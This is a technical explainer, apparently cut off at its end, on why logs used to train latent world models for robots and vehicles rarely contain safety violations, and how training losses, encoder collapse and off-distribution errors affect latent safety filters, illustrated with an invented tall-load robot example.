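# Sparse coverage of constraint violations in data used to train latent dynamics models

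## What is a latent dynamics model, and why are violations rare in its data?

A latent dynamics model, usually called a world model in the literature, is a machine-learning model that predicts how a situation will change when a robot or vehicle takes an action. An encoder turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into a latent, a vector of numbers that represents the current situation and is usually much smaller than the images. A predictor takes the latent and an action and outputs the latent for the next moment. Feeding that output back in with another action gives the latent after that, so the model can predict a whole trajectory without the robot moving. Engineers use these predicted trajectories to plan, to train control policies and to check whether an action is safe before the robot takes it.

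The safety check depends on states near or past an accident. Engineers mostly train these models on logs of ordinary operation, which contain very few such states.

In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the encoder as $z_t = e(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$. The encoder uses the history because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. They write the predictor as a probability distribution over the next latent given $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. The distribution may also cover the next observation, the reward and a safety cost. They warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe, so a latent that suffices for the task may not suffice for safety.

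### The training losses

What ends up in the latent depends on the loss that training makes small. A reconstruction loss uses a third network, a decoder $D$, which redraws the observation from the latent, and it penalises the difference from the original:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert D(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2$$

A next-latent loss skips the redrawing. It compares the output of the predictor $P$ with the latent that the encoder $E$ gives for the observation that actually came next:

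$$L_{\text{next}} = \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A label-prediction loss needs human or automatic annotation. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the constraint is broken at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q(z_t)$ be a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is broken:

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\left[c_t \log q(z_t) + (1-c_t)\log(1-q(z_t))\right]$$

Only this last formula involves safety, and many world models omit it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three ways to use the labels. Engineers can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, add the label loss to the training of the world model itself, or train a second encoder on the labels alone and use it alongside the first. In the first design, the classifier can use only the information the encoder happened to keep.

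### A robot with a tall load

In this invented example, a robot carries a tall load across a room. The true state is (x, y, tilt), the robot's position on the floor and the lean of the load, but the robot receives only camera images. The load falls when the size of the tilt reaches 1. The log holds 100,000 transitions, each consisting of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. The size of the tilt is between 0.8 and 1 in 50 of these transitions and never reaches 1. The variances of x, y and tilt in the log are 1, 0.25 and 0.01, so a typical tilt is about 0.1, and a tilt of 0.8 is eight standard deviations from upright.

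A violation is a state that breaks the constraint, here any state with a tilt of size 1 or more. A state is unrecoverable if it breaks no constraint yet but leaves the robot no way to prevent a violation. Many papers call such states infeasible. Suppose that in each step gravity adds a third of the current tilt and the arm can add or remove at most 0.3. At a tilt of 0.9, gravity adds 0.3 and the arm can remove 0.3, so the tilt can be held at 0.9. Above 0.9, gravity adds more than the arm can remove. A tilt of 0.95 grows to 0.967, then 0.989, then 1.019, even with the arm correcting as hard as it can. Near-boundary states are those close to a violation or close to being unrecoverable, and in this log they are the 50 transitions between 0.8 and 1.

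### Reading a constraint from a latent

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter, which makes safety decisions from a latent state. The filter is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. This computation usually requires the true state and equations of motion, but the filter uses a world model and some labelled images instead.

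First they train a failure classifier $\ell$, which gives each latent a score, or margin, that should be positive for safe situations and negative for failures. With safe images $o^+$ and failure images $o^-$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{o^+} \max\left(0,\ \delta - \ell(E(o^+))\right) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{o^-} \max\left(0,\ \delta + \ell(E(o^-))\right)$$

The loss is zero for safe images that score above a small positive number $\delta$ and for failure images that score below $-\delta$.

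The classifier recognises a load that has fallen. It does not recognise one that is about to. For that they solve the safety Bellman equation, which for a predictor without randomness reads

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(P(z,a))\right\}$$

The value $V(z)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it acts as well as it can. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the same equation and interprets a negative value to mean that the system will fail despite its best efforts. For example, suppose a latent represents the tilt exactly and the margin is 1 minus the size of the tilt. At a tilt of 0.85, the margin is 0.15 and the arm can bring the load back, so the value is also 0.15. At a tilt of 0.95, the margin is still positive at 0.05, but along the best available path it falls to 0.033, 0.011 and then −0.019, so the value is negative.

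An exact solution is out of reach for a real latent, which in one of their experiments has 544 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the model's imagination, that is, on trajectories the predictor generates. They also add a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that repeated updates settle on one solution:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(P(z,a))\right\}$$

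At runtime the filter takes the proposed action, predicts the next latent and looks up its value. If the value exceeds a threshold (0.4 in the simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real robot), the action goes through. Otherwise the robot executes a fallback action, the one its safety policy rates highest. Suppose the load leans at 0.5 and the planner proposes a swing that adds 0.3. Gravity alone brings the tilt to 0.667, and the swing raises it to 0.967. Nothing has fallen yet, so the classifier alone would pass the action. But its value is too low, so the filter would substitute a correction that brings the tilt down to 0.367.

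The difference appeared in a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a 28-step sequence, the classifier flagged only the last frame, after the blocks had fallen, while the value function flagged step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

This worked with data that included failures. For a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of lifting it and spilling. They write that world models need diverse data to predict the consequences of actions, and that the filter "can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict", so training has to include some unsafe data. Coverage is how much of the relevant set of states and actions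 the data include, and how densely. The data have to cover actions as well as states. When the team trained a model of a simulated car on data with no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

### Why logs mostly end well

Logs rarely look like the Skittles data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) observes that the widely used driving datasets consist almost entirely of collision-free driving. Crashes are rare on public roads, staging enough of them would be too dangerous, and the drivers and safety operators who record the data avoid most potential collisions. The risky moments that are logged almost always end safely too. The paper calls this survivorship bias because the model can learn what follows a dangerous situation only from the cases that ended safely.

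In robotics, violations mostly endanger equipment, which costs money to repair or replace. *DROID* (2024), a dataset of 76,000 robot-arm trajectories collected over twelve months, lists safety among the difficulties of collection, along with the cost of hardware and labour. People also take steps to prevent damage while recording. When Nakamura and colleagues wanted 100 demonstrations of a bad way to lift the Skittles bag, to train a deliberately poor policy, they sealed the opening first. The recordings therefore show the dangerous motion without any sweets spilling.

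Filtering also makes violations rare. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, finds that dataset builders frequently discard failed and near-failed trajectories or label them only coarsely. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, a scripted expert performs each task, and an episode stays in the training set only if it earns a full score and the arms never touch themselves or each other. The builders discard any other episode and record a replacement. This happens in simulation, where a dropped object costs nothing, so expense cannot be the whole explanation. Such datasets are mostly used to train policies by imitation, and those policies should not learn to copy mistakes.

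Later users filter the data again. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, cut DROID down to 74,604 episodes, all marked successful. Quality control can make such filtering easier. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), another manipulation dataset, staff review videos and annotate irregularities under twelve criteria, including unintended contact and task failure. Every benchmark produces evaluation runs, which are an obvious place to look for failures, but *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) compared eight real-world robot benchmarks and found none that released its runs as a labelled collection.

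### The last frame before a rescue

Interventions make violations rarer and, worse, omit or distort the transitions that lead to them. If the load leans to 0.95 and a technician catches it and stops the run, an annotator who labels frames by what they show correctly marks the last frame safe, because the load has not fallen. Yet the load was three steps from falling whatever the robot did, and the log contains none of those steps. The Bellman equation needs them because the value at 0.95 is negative only if the predictor carries the tilt past 1. With no such transition in the data, the sign of the value depends on extrapolation. If the recording continues through the catch, the data contain a transition from 0.95 back to upright, and training rewards a predictor for reproducing it even though the technician's catch is not among the robot's actions.

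Other labelling schemes treat this frame differently. Mootz and colleagues label a transition by whether a backup policy, a fixed fallback controller, would recover after the action. Under that rule the frame at 0.95 is unsafe, but finding this out requires running the backup from that frame, because the catch kept the outcome out of the real log. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) gives every time step the label of its whole episode and counts near-failures as failed episodes. It would probably label a run with a caught load as a failure, including the first seconds, when the load was upright and nothing was wrong.

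Data from Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, give some idea of how many contacts human interventions hide. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Waymo also simulated what its software would have done if the operators had not taken over and found 29 more contacts, so the takeovers hid more contacts than the log recorded. A takeover alone is still weak evidence of danger, because more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. The simulations also depend on models of how other drivers would have braked or swerved. The 29 situations were recoverable in the strict sense, because the operators avoided contact by driving. They led to contact only under the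 software of the time, whereas no motion of the robot arm could have saved the load at 0.95.

The models' predictions also tend to end safely. The Wisconsin team took 100 real accidents and gave two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, the view half a second before impact and the path the car actually drove. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the scenes and GEM in 12. The team's own model, which it also trained on accident videos, generated collisions in 86. Other differences may explain part of that gap. The new model has an extra loss that emphasises other road users, and its training clips come from the same video collection as the test scenes. Even without the comparison, 9 and 12 are very low counts for predictions that start half a second before a real collision.

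Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found something similar for robot arms. On simulated grasps, many of which failed, the best of five pretrained world models predicted the object's motion only 10.4% more accurately than a baseline that repeats the first frame, so that nothing moves. Two models did worse than the baseline. The researchers attribute this to training data full of successes. That can be only part of the explanation, because one of the models for which they give a breakdown did poorly on both kinds of clip, with an average error of 9.44 on those related to failure and 8.67 on the rest.

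### Absent, rare, or of the wrong kind

"Too few violations" can describe three quite different logs. The log of the tall load has no violations at all, meaning no transitions with a tilt of 1 or more. The second term of the classifier loss then has no examples to average, and reweighting the data cannot supply them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) includes a similar case, a world model trained on data in which the robot never enters the failure set. Learning a policy from such safe-only data is a separate research field.

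Now suppose that 20 of the 100,000 transitions end in a fall. Violations are then present but rare, roughly as in Waymo's record of 18 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about one every 340,000 miles. Reweighting can help here, though it may not be applied to every part of the system. The classifier loss of Nakamura and colleagues averages failure frames and safe frames separately, so the frames from the 20 falls carry as much total weight as all the safe frames. An ordinary prediction loss weights all transitions equally, so the falls get 0.02% of the weight. The classifier could then learn to recognise a fallen load while the predictor never predicts one.

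A dataset can also contain many failures that are not safety violations. Selvaraj and colleagues released 3,118 runs of robot policies, 73% of which failed at their task. For example, all 270 attempts to clip a cable into place failed, but leaving the cable unclipped did not endanger anything. The flag that marks the end of a failed run records when the operator gave up, so it does not show whether the robot could still have recovered.

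Failures of the right type can still be too far from the boundary between success and failure. *WorldGuide* (2026), a method for training robot policies with a world model, therefore draws its failures from two sources. Random disturbances in a simulator supply coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects. Half-trained versions of the policy supply close calls, such as a grip released slightly too early, which cover the boundary densely. Anyone collecting violations deliberately also has to decide which kinds to collect. Knocking the tall load from upright to the floor in a single step ten thousand times would add ten thousand violations to the log, but the log would still have only 50 transitions between 0.8 and 1.

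## Does training make an encoder keep what a constraint depends on?

More transitions between 0.8 and 1 would help a safety check only if the encoder puts the tilt into the latent, which depends on the training loss. Training tends to keep a variable when keeping it lowers the average loss over the log, and a variable that hardly changes in the log has little effect on that average. Safety requires retention, which means that the latent alone determines the value of a safety predicate. A safety predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the true state, such as "the load has fallen".

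### What it costs to drop the tilt

Suppose for simplicity that the robot receives x, y and tilt directly instead of through a camera. The three are uncorrelated in the log and have mean zero, and the latent holds two numbers. With a linear encoder and decoder, the reconstruction loss is smallest when the latent keeps the directions of largest variance, as in principal component analysis. Dropping x would add 1 to the average squared error, dropping y would add 0.25, and dropping tilt adds 0.01. The encoder therefore outputs x and y, and the decoder outputs zero for tilt. The total variance is 1.26, so dropping tilt loses 0.8% of it.

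At a tilt of 1, the decoder still outputs an upright load. The squared error there is 1.0, a hundred times the training average, but training never computes it because the log has no such state. The 50 transitions with tilts between 0.8 and 1 enter the loss with an error between 0.64 and 1 each, but averaged over 100,000 transitions they add at most 0.0005. An upright load and a fallen one at the same place on the floor have identical latents, so no classifier that uses only this latent can tell them apart, however many labelled falls it is trained on.

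Which variable the encoder drops depends on the units. If engineers recorded tilt on a scale ten times finer, its variance would be 1 and the encoder would drop y instead. With camera images, the scale depends on how much the pixels change, so a bulky load that fills half the picture is more likely to be represented than a thin pole. A latent with three numbers would keep all the variables in this example. Real latents have hundreds of numbers, but camera images also vary in far more than three ways.

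### Total and selective collapse

The next-latent loss has a different weakness. It is zero if the encoder maps every observation to the same latent, because the predictor is then always right. This failure, called total collapse, is a particular risk for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are world models that train the encoder and predictor together and have no decoder. Engineers usually prevent it with a regulariser, an extra loss term that spreads the latents out. VICReg penalises latent coordinates that vary too little or are correlated with each other. SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution departs from a standard bell curve.

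Neither regulariser refers to any particular feature of the world, so the latents can be well spread out and still omit a state variable, which is selective collapse. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gives a simple example in which a dot moves across a noisy background, with noise that stays fixed during each video but differs between videos. If the latent captures the noise but not the dot, it never changes within a video, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged makes no error. The differences between videos supply all the spread that VICReg requires, so every term of the loss is zero even though the latent contains no information about the dot.

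The same researchers trained models on images with several dots, one moved by the actions and one stationary within each video. They fitted a linear readout to recover each dot's position. The table gives the root-mean-square error on a square with sides of length 1.

| Training loss | Dot moved by the actions | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|
| Next-latent with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.066 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.272 |
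| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| None (always guess the centre) | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Inverse dynamics trains a network to infer the robot's action between two consecutive observations from their latents. Each of the first two losses led the encoder to keep information about one dot and lose most of the information about the other. Reconstruction preserved both, but the images were tiny and the dots were equally prominent, unlike the variables in the tall-load log.

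Selective collapse can also be useful. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below, with SIGReg at every level. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost much of the detail of its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. Planning success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three. The effect was weak in environments where the fastest variable changed less than twice as fast as the slowest. For the tall load, a safety filter should probably read the lowest level, because tilt can grow by a third in a single step and a level that predicts far ahead may well drop it.

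### When the missing variable grows

Losing a variable matters most if small errors in it grow. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, work out exactly what a controller needs from a latent in the linear case. The state $s_t$ follows $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$ and the latent is $z_t = Fs_t$, up to a constant. They assume that a controller with access to the full state could stabilise the system, and that the raw observations reveal that state. Their first lemma states that a controller reading only the latents, including all past ones, can stabilise the system if and only if no nonzero direction $v$ satisfies

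$$Av = \lambda v, \qquad Fv = 0, \qquad |\lambda| \geq 1$$

The first equation describes a direction that the dynamics only rescale, by a factor of $\lambda$ per step. The second means that moving in this direction does not change the latent. The third means that a deviation in this direction does not die out by itself. Control theorists call a system detectable through $F$ when no such direction exists.

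For the tall load, $v$ is the tilt direction and $\lambda$ is 4/3. Suppose two runs start at the same x and y, one with the load upright and the other with a tilt of 0.1. A latent that holds only x and y is the same in both, so a deterministic controller sends both the same commands. Those commands shift both tilts equally, and the gap between the tilts grows by a third per step. After eleven steps the gap would be 2.4. A load stays up only while its tilt is between −1 and 1, so at least one of the two would have fallen by then. Dropping tilt from the latent would do less harm if a leaning load also pulled the robot sideways, because $v$ would then have an x component and the controller could infer the lean from the drift.

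Their second lemma shows that training can reach this situation while minimizing both the prediction loss and the SIGReg term. They consider a system whose state splits into stable and unstable coordinates, where the unstable coordinates do not influence the stable ones. The encoder discards all the unstable coordinates and rescales the stable ones to a standard normal distribution. The predictor can forecast the stable coordinates exactly, so the prediction loss is zero. The latents also have the distribution that SIGReg targets, so that term is at its minimum too.

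The same recipe works for the robot. Let the latent be (x, 2y), which gives both coordinates a variance of 1, and suppose that x and y depend only on the wheel commands. The predictor adds the wheel commands and makes no error. If x and y are normally distributed in the log, both terms of the loss are at their minimum.

The lemma shows that such an encoder is among the best possible ones, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that the latent has fewer numbers than the state has variables. If the two were equal, SIGReg alone would force a linear encoder to encode every variable. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the problem arises in large nonlinear encoders.

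### Reconstructing the actions

Toso and colleagues propose a form of inverse dynamics as the remedy. An extra network $D$ receives the first and last latent of a stretch of $H$ steps and has to reconstruct every action in between:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \left\lVert [D(z_t, z_{t+H})]_k - a_{t+k} \right\rVert^2$$

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) had already used a loss on recovered actions to prevent collapse. The new theorem shows that, in a linear system, if the reconstruction is exact and the actions in the data vary enough, such a loss makes the encoder keep every direction that the actions can reach within $H$ steps. From a fixed starting state, only the actions can change the final latent. If the encoder dropped a reachable direction, two different action sequences could end in the same latent, and $D$ would recover at least one of them incorrectly.

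"Vary enough" means that, from almost every starting state in the data, the possible action sequences fill an open region, so every action can vary a little in every direction independently of the others. The theorem also requires that the number of action values in the stretch not exceed the number of latent coordinates or the number of state variables. The robot has three commands, two for the wheels and one for the arm, so a latent with two coordinates is too small for even a single step.

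A second theorem explains why longer stretches favour the unstable directions. The effect of an early action keeps growing along an unstable direction and fades along a stable one. An arm push that at first changes the tilt by 0.1 has changed it by 0.42 five steps later, which makes the push easier to read from the final latent.

### What happened in simulation

The clearest results come from CartPole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Toso and colleagues trained encoders on images together with the cart's position, the pole's angle and both velocities. They computed a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller, from a linear approximation of the learned predictor around the upright position. When the encoder was trained with prediction and SIGReg, the controller succeeded in none of ten trials and kept the system near upright for 20% of the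 steps. When it was trained with one-step prediction and action reconstruction, the controller succeeded in all ten and kept the system near upright for 99.9% of the steps.

The first encoder had not necessarily lost the pole's angle. With the same SIGReg model, a planner that samples many action sequences and replans at every step balanced the pole in all ten trials, and a gradient-based planner did so in nine. The researchers accept that the model retained enough information for these planners. However, it did not capture the dynamics accurately close to upright. In a further test, the researchers removed the images, gave the encoder the pole's angle directly, and used a simpler predictor. The LQR controller failed in every trial, even with action reconstruction. A controller can therefore fail because of a poor predictor as well as a poor latent.

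On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the gap was large even with a planner. Planning with the true simulator moved the robot forward 14.43 metres on average, compared with 9.15 metres for the model with action reconstruction and 0.06 and 0.66 metres for the two SIGReg models. The difference was much smaller on PointMaze, where a ball-like robot has to reach a goal in a maze and there are no unstable dynamics. One SIGReg model reached the goal in 90% of trials with the sampling planner and 60% with LQR, compared with 100% and 80% for one of the models with action reconstruction. This pattern fits the theory, but each figure comes from only ten trials, and the paper lists a single random seed for training.

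### Why a cautious log may not be enough

These models learned from varied data. Three quarters of the CartPole trajectories used either no control or random control, and half of the Walker2D trajectories came from a random policy. Toso and colleagues observe that a policy which avoids failure will rarely produce the large deviations that reveal an unstable direction. They imitated this in a small linear example by making the starting states vary thirty times less along the unstable direction than along the stable one. Action reconstruction still recovered the unstable direction, but 70% of the runs in that example used random actions.

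A log of cautious operation may break the theorem's condition on actions, though this is an inference from the theorem and they did not test it. Suppose the robot's software sets the arm command from the robot's position on the route, bracing the load the same way before each corner. Then $D$ can read the arm command from x and y, and the loss reaches zero with no tilt in the latent. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) raises the related objection that action decoders given two latents side by side can exploit clues that correlate with the action, without constraining the transition. Its own method decodes the action from the difference between the latents.

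Breaking the condition removes the guarantee, but the encoder may still keep the tilt. If the arm always corrected in proportion to the lean, the log would contain no free variation in the arm command, but $D$ would still need the tilt to reconstruct that command. The more common problem may be that the arm hardly moves. If its commands vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, ignoring them adds 0.0004 to the squared error, which is less than the 0.01 that dropping the tilt added to the reconstruction error.

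Some constraints also depend on things that the actions do not move, such as a patch of wet floor. Inverse dynamics training would probably not make an encoder keep these, since it gave an error of 0.272 in locating the stationary dot, hardly better than guessing the centre.

### When every label reads "safe"

Training on safety labels looks like the direct solution. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, train a world model whose decoders predict observations, rewards and costs from the latent, so an error about a cost also changes the encoder. Their agent learns by acting in a simulator, and the costs it incurs enter its data. The log of the tall load has no costs at all. Every $c_t$ is 0, and the label loss shrinks to

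$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log(1 - q(z_t))$$

A classifier that outputs 0 for every latent makes this loss zero and is 100% accurate on any held-out part of the log, but the encoder learns nothing about tilt from it. If $q$ is a logistic function of $w \cdot z + b$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent is $q\,w$. Lowering the constant $b$ alone can push $q$ towards 0, and the gradient then goes to 0 as well.

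When the data contain only a few falls, labeling them has little effect on what the encoder keeps unless engineers give the falls extra weight. For example, if 20 of 100,000 transitions are falls, a classifier that always predicts a fall probability of 0.0002 has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.0019, so even a perfect classifier would lower the loss by only that much. Researchers can measure the effect of the labels by training encoders with and without them.

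Bisimulation has a similar weakness. It is a way of deciding which states a latent may merge. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines a distance that is zero exactly when two states give the same rewards and have matching transitions under every action. Many learning methods use a version that follows a single policy. With a safety cost $c$ added to the reward $r$, it reads

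$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + |c_i - c_j| + \gamma\, W(d)(P_i, P_j)$$

$W$ measures how far apart the two distributions over next states are, using the same distance $d$. Training arranges the latents so that the distances between them match $d$.

If every cost in the data is 0, the middle term is always 0. Suppose the reward depends only on progress along the route. A load tilted at 0.5 and an upright load at the same place then earn the same rewards as long as both stay up, so the distance between them is 0 and training pushes their latents together. The version that covers every action would separate them in principle, because two hard pushes topple the first load but not the second. But estimating that difference requires transitions in which a load falls.

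In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) prove that under the single-policy bisimulation metric with exact dynamics, the largest distance between any two states is at most a constant times the largest difference in reward. If the reward never varies, all distances are zero and the encoder may collapse totally. If the reward varies but the cost is constant, the encoder may keep what the reward depends on and lose what only the cost depends on. The paper's experiments are less clear-cut. When they shrank the range of pole angles that earns a reward in CartPole to 1% of its usual size, an earlier bisimulation method failed, but its latents grew out of control instead of collapsing.

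They repair the method by limiting the size of the latents, adding inverse dynamics, and giving a bonus reward for transitions that the model predicts badly. The bonus helps an agent that can explore, which is impossible with a fixed log. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the actual reward difference with one computed from a learned reward predictor, and proves that distances then stay above zero where the true reward is always zero, which prevents total collapse. This would probably not make the encoder keep the tilt, because training a cost predictor only on zeros gives it no signal for distinguishing a leaning load from an upright one.

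### The objective or the data?

The latent may lack the tilt in all these cases, but the right fix depends on the cause. In the linear example, the main cause is the objective. The log contains leaning loads, but errors in their tilt add little to the reconstruction loss. If engineers multiplied the squared error in tilt by a little more than 25, the two-number latent would keep tilt and drop y. To get the same result by changing only the data, they would have to add more than 32,000 transitions with a tilt of 1 or −1 to the log. With a third number, the latent could keep both tilt and y.

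More data would not help with the construction with (x, 2y). As long as a fallen load does not affect how the wheels move the robot, the prediction loss stays at exactly zero even with ten thousand recorded falls.

If every label is "safe", the problem is in the data, and reweighting cannot fix it. Action reconstruction can fail in the same way if the arm's position on its route determines every action in the log.

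Engineers who build on a frozen encoder, trained by someone else on other images, cannot recover information it has discarded by changing their objective or their logged data. Toso and colleagues tried action reconstruction on top of two frozen encoders, iBOT and DINOv2. The best iBOT version balanced the pole in every LQR trial, but every DINOv2 version failed under LQR. The researchers write that the method cannot recover information that the frozen encoder has discarded, but their measurements suggest another reason for this failure. DINOv2 exaggerated small movements of the pole by a factor of 22 to 26, and one DINOv2 version still succeeded in every trial with the sampling planner.

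Sometimes the information never reaches the encoder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, examined published JEPA models that encode one image at a time. Linear readouts recovered positions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98 but did no better than chance on velocities, which a single sharp image does not show.

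## How does a learned latent represent states it has never seen?

An encoder can represent a load's tilt in every logged state and still fail to represent it in states outside the log. Training computes the loss only on logged observations, so two encoders with the same loss may encode a fallen load differently. One may extend the pattern it learned from small tilts and place the fallen load further out in the same direction. Another may give the fallen load the same latent as a slightly tilted one. The second case is an example of off-distribution collapse, where observations from regions with little or no training data receive the latents of familiar observations.

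### A tilt of 1.1 encoded as 0.3

Suppose the robot with the tall load has a latent of three numbers, enough to hold x, y and tilt. The encoder in this example copies x and y exactly. It also copies the tilt up to a size of 0.3, but outputs 0.3 for anything larger, or −0.3 if the load leans the other way. Neural networks can level off like this because many of them contain functions with bounded outputs.

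The encoder's flat part adds almost nothing to the training error. The 50 transitions with tilts between 0.8 and 1 have errors of 0.5 to 0.7, which add at most 0.00025 to the average squared error. If the other tilts are roughly normally distributed, the few above 0.3 add far less. Dropping the tilt altogether would have added 0.01, so this encoder keeps more than 97% of the variance in tilt.

Now suppose the load falls and comes to rest at a tilt of 1.1, and the encoder maps an image of it to 0.3. Even a failure classifier that correctly computes 1 minus the size of the tilt then outputs a margin of 0.7, when the true margin is −0.1. The value function also outputs 0.7, because the arm can easily straighten a load that leans at 0.3. The predictor starts from the same latent. Gravity adds 0.1 and a full correction removes 0.3, so the predicted tilt is 0.1, which is nearly upright. The next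 camera image does not correct the error, because the encoder maps that image to 0.3 as well.

The error matters more at a tilt of 0.85, where the arm can still save the load, than after the load has fallen. The encoder outputs 0.3 at this tilt too. If the planner proposes a swing that adds 0.3, the predictor gives a tilt of 0.7. The arm could recover from that tilt, so a filter that passes every action with a positive value would allow the swing. The real tilt would then go from 0.85 to 1.43. With a correct latent, the filter would have replaced the swing with a full correction, which would have lowered the tilt to 0.83.

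Labelled falls would not help while the encoder stays frozen, just as they would not help with a latent that omits the tilt entirely. A new classifier would either miss the falls or raise an alarm at every lean of 0.3 or more. The predictor can also make errors that the encoder did not cause. One world model, trained on data with no visits to the failure region, predicted that a simulated car would jump back out of that region.

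### Feature collapse in earlier work

Researchers had already described this problem as feature collapse while studying how an image classifier could report low confidence on unfamiliar images after a single pass. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), which credits the term to a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, considers a network that turns each image into a list of features and passes them to a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions are confident near its training examples and uncertain far from them. If the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, the predictions for both are confident. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), this happens because a classifier can discard much of its input when relying on a few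 accidental correlations gives better results on the training data.

The usual remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. An encoder $E$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that, for any two observations $o$ and $o'$,

$$c\,\lVert o - o' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert E(o) - E(o') \rVert \;\leq\; C\,\lVert o - o' \rVert$$

The left-hand inequality prevents collapse by ensuring that two different observations never share a latent. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that this kind of regularisation separated familiar and unfamiliar images that otherwise overlapped in feature space.

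*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested a reconstruction loss on classifiers and found that some features still collapsed completely, even though a decoder needs information about everything in an image to redraw it. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced the collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. A world model relies on its decoder much more heavily than these classifiers did, so the result may not transfer fully.

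The bi-Lipschitz guarantee may also be weak for the tall load. It bounds the distance between latents by the distance between images, and if the load is a thin pole, images at 0.85 and 1.1 differ in few pixels. The inequality then allows their latents to be nearly equal.

Training the encoder on safety labels could encourage feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers to give all inputs of one class nearly the same features. If annotators label only what a frame shows, they will mark both upright loads and loads at 0.95 as "safe", and training on those labels could lead the encoder to merge them.

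### Hallucination in a large world model

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for such errors in a world model trained on many tasks. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but differs from what would really happen, and they argue that poor coverage is the main cause.

Hansen and Wang's dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated control tasks. These include walking, moving objects with a robot arm, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. The data are far more varied than a typical robot log because they mix expert behaviour with random actions, added noise and human play. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests. They first trained the encoder and decoder to reconstruct partly hidden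 images, then froze both and trained the predictor on the latents.

They distinguish three kinds of hallucination. A perceptual hallucination is present before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, for instance, the encoder and decoder may redraw the robot and goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from the training data. A fallen load redrawn as leaning only slightly would be the same kind of error.

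In an action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang swap actions between examples and count the actions as ignored if the prediction error grows by less than 10%. A safety filter built on such a predictor could not distinguish a correction from a push, because the predicted tilt would be the same for both.

A scene-diverging hallucination is a physically implausible prediction that appears in longer rollouts. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. With the tall load, the model might predict that the load falls over and then stands up again. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than a copy of the last observed frame.

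### Three warning signals

Each signal uses only the model's own outputs, so it needs no labels and no extra training. The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result has moved:

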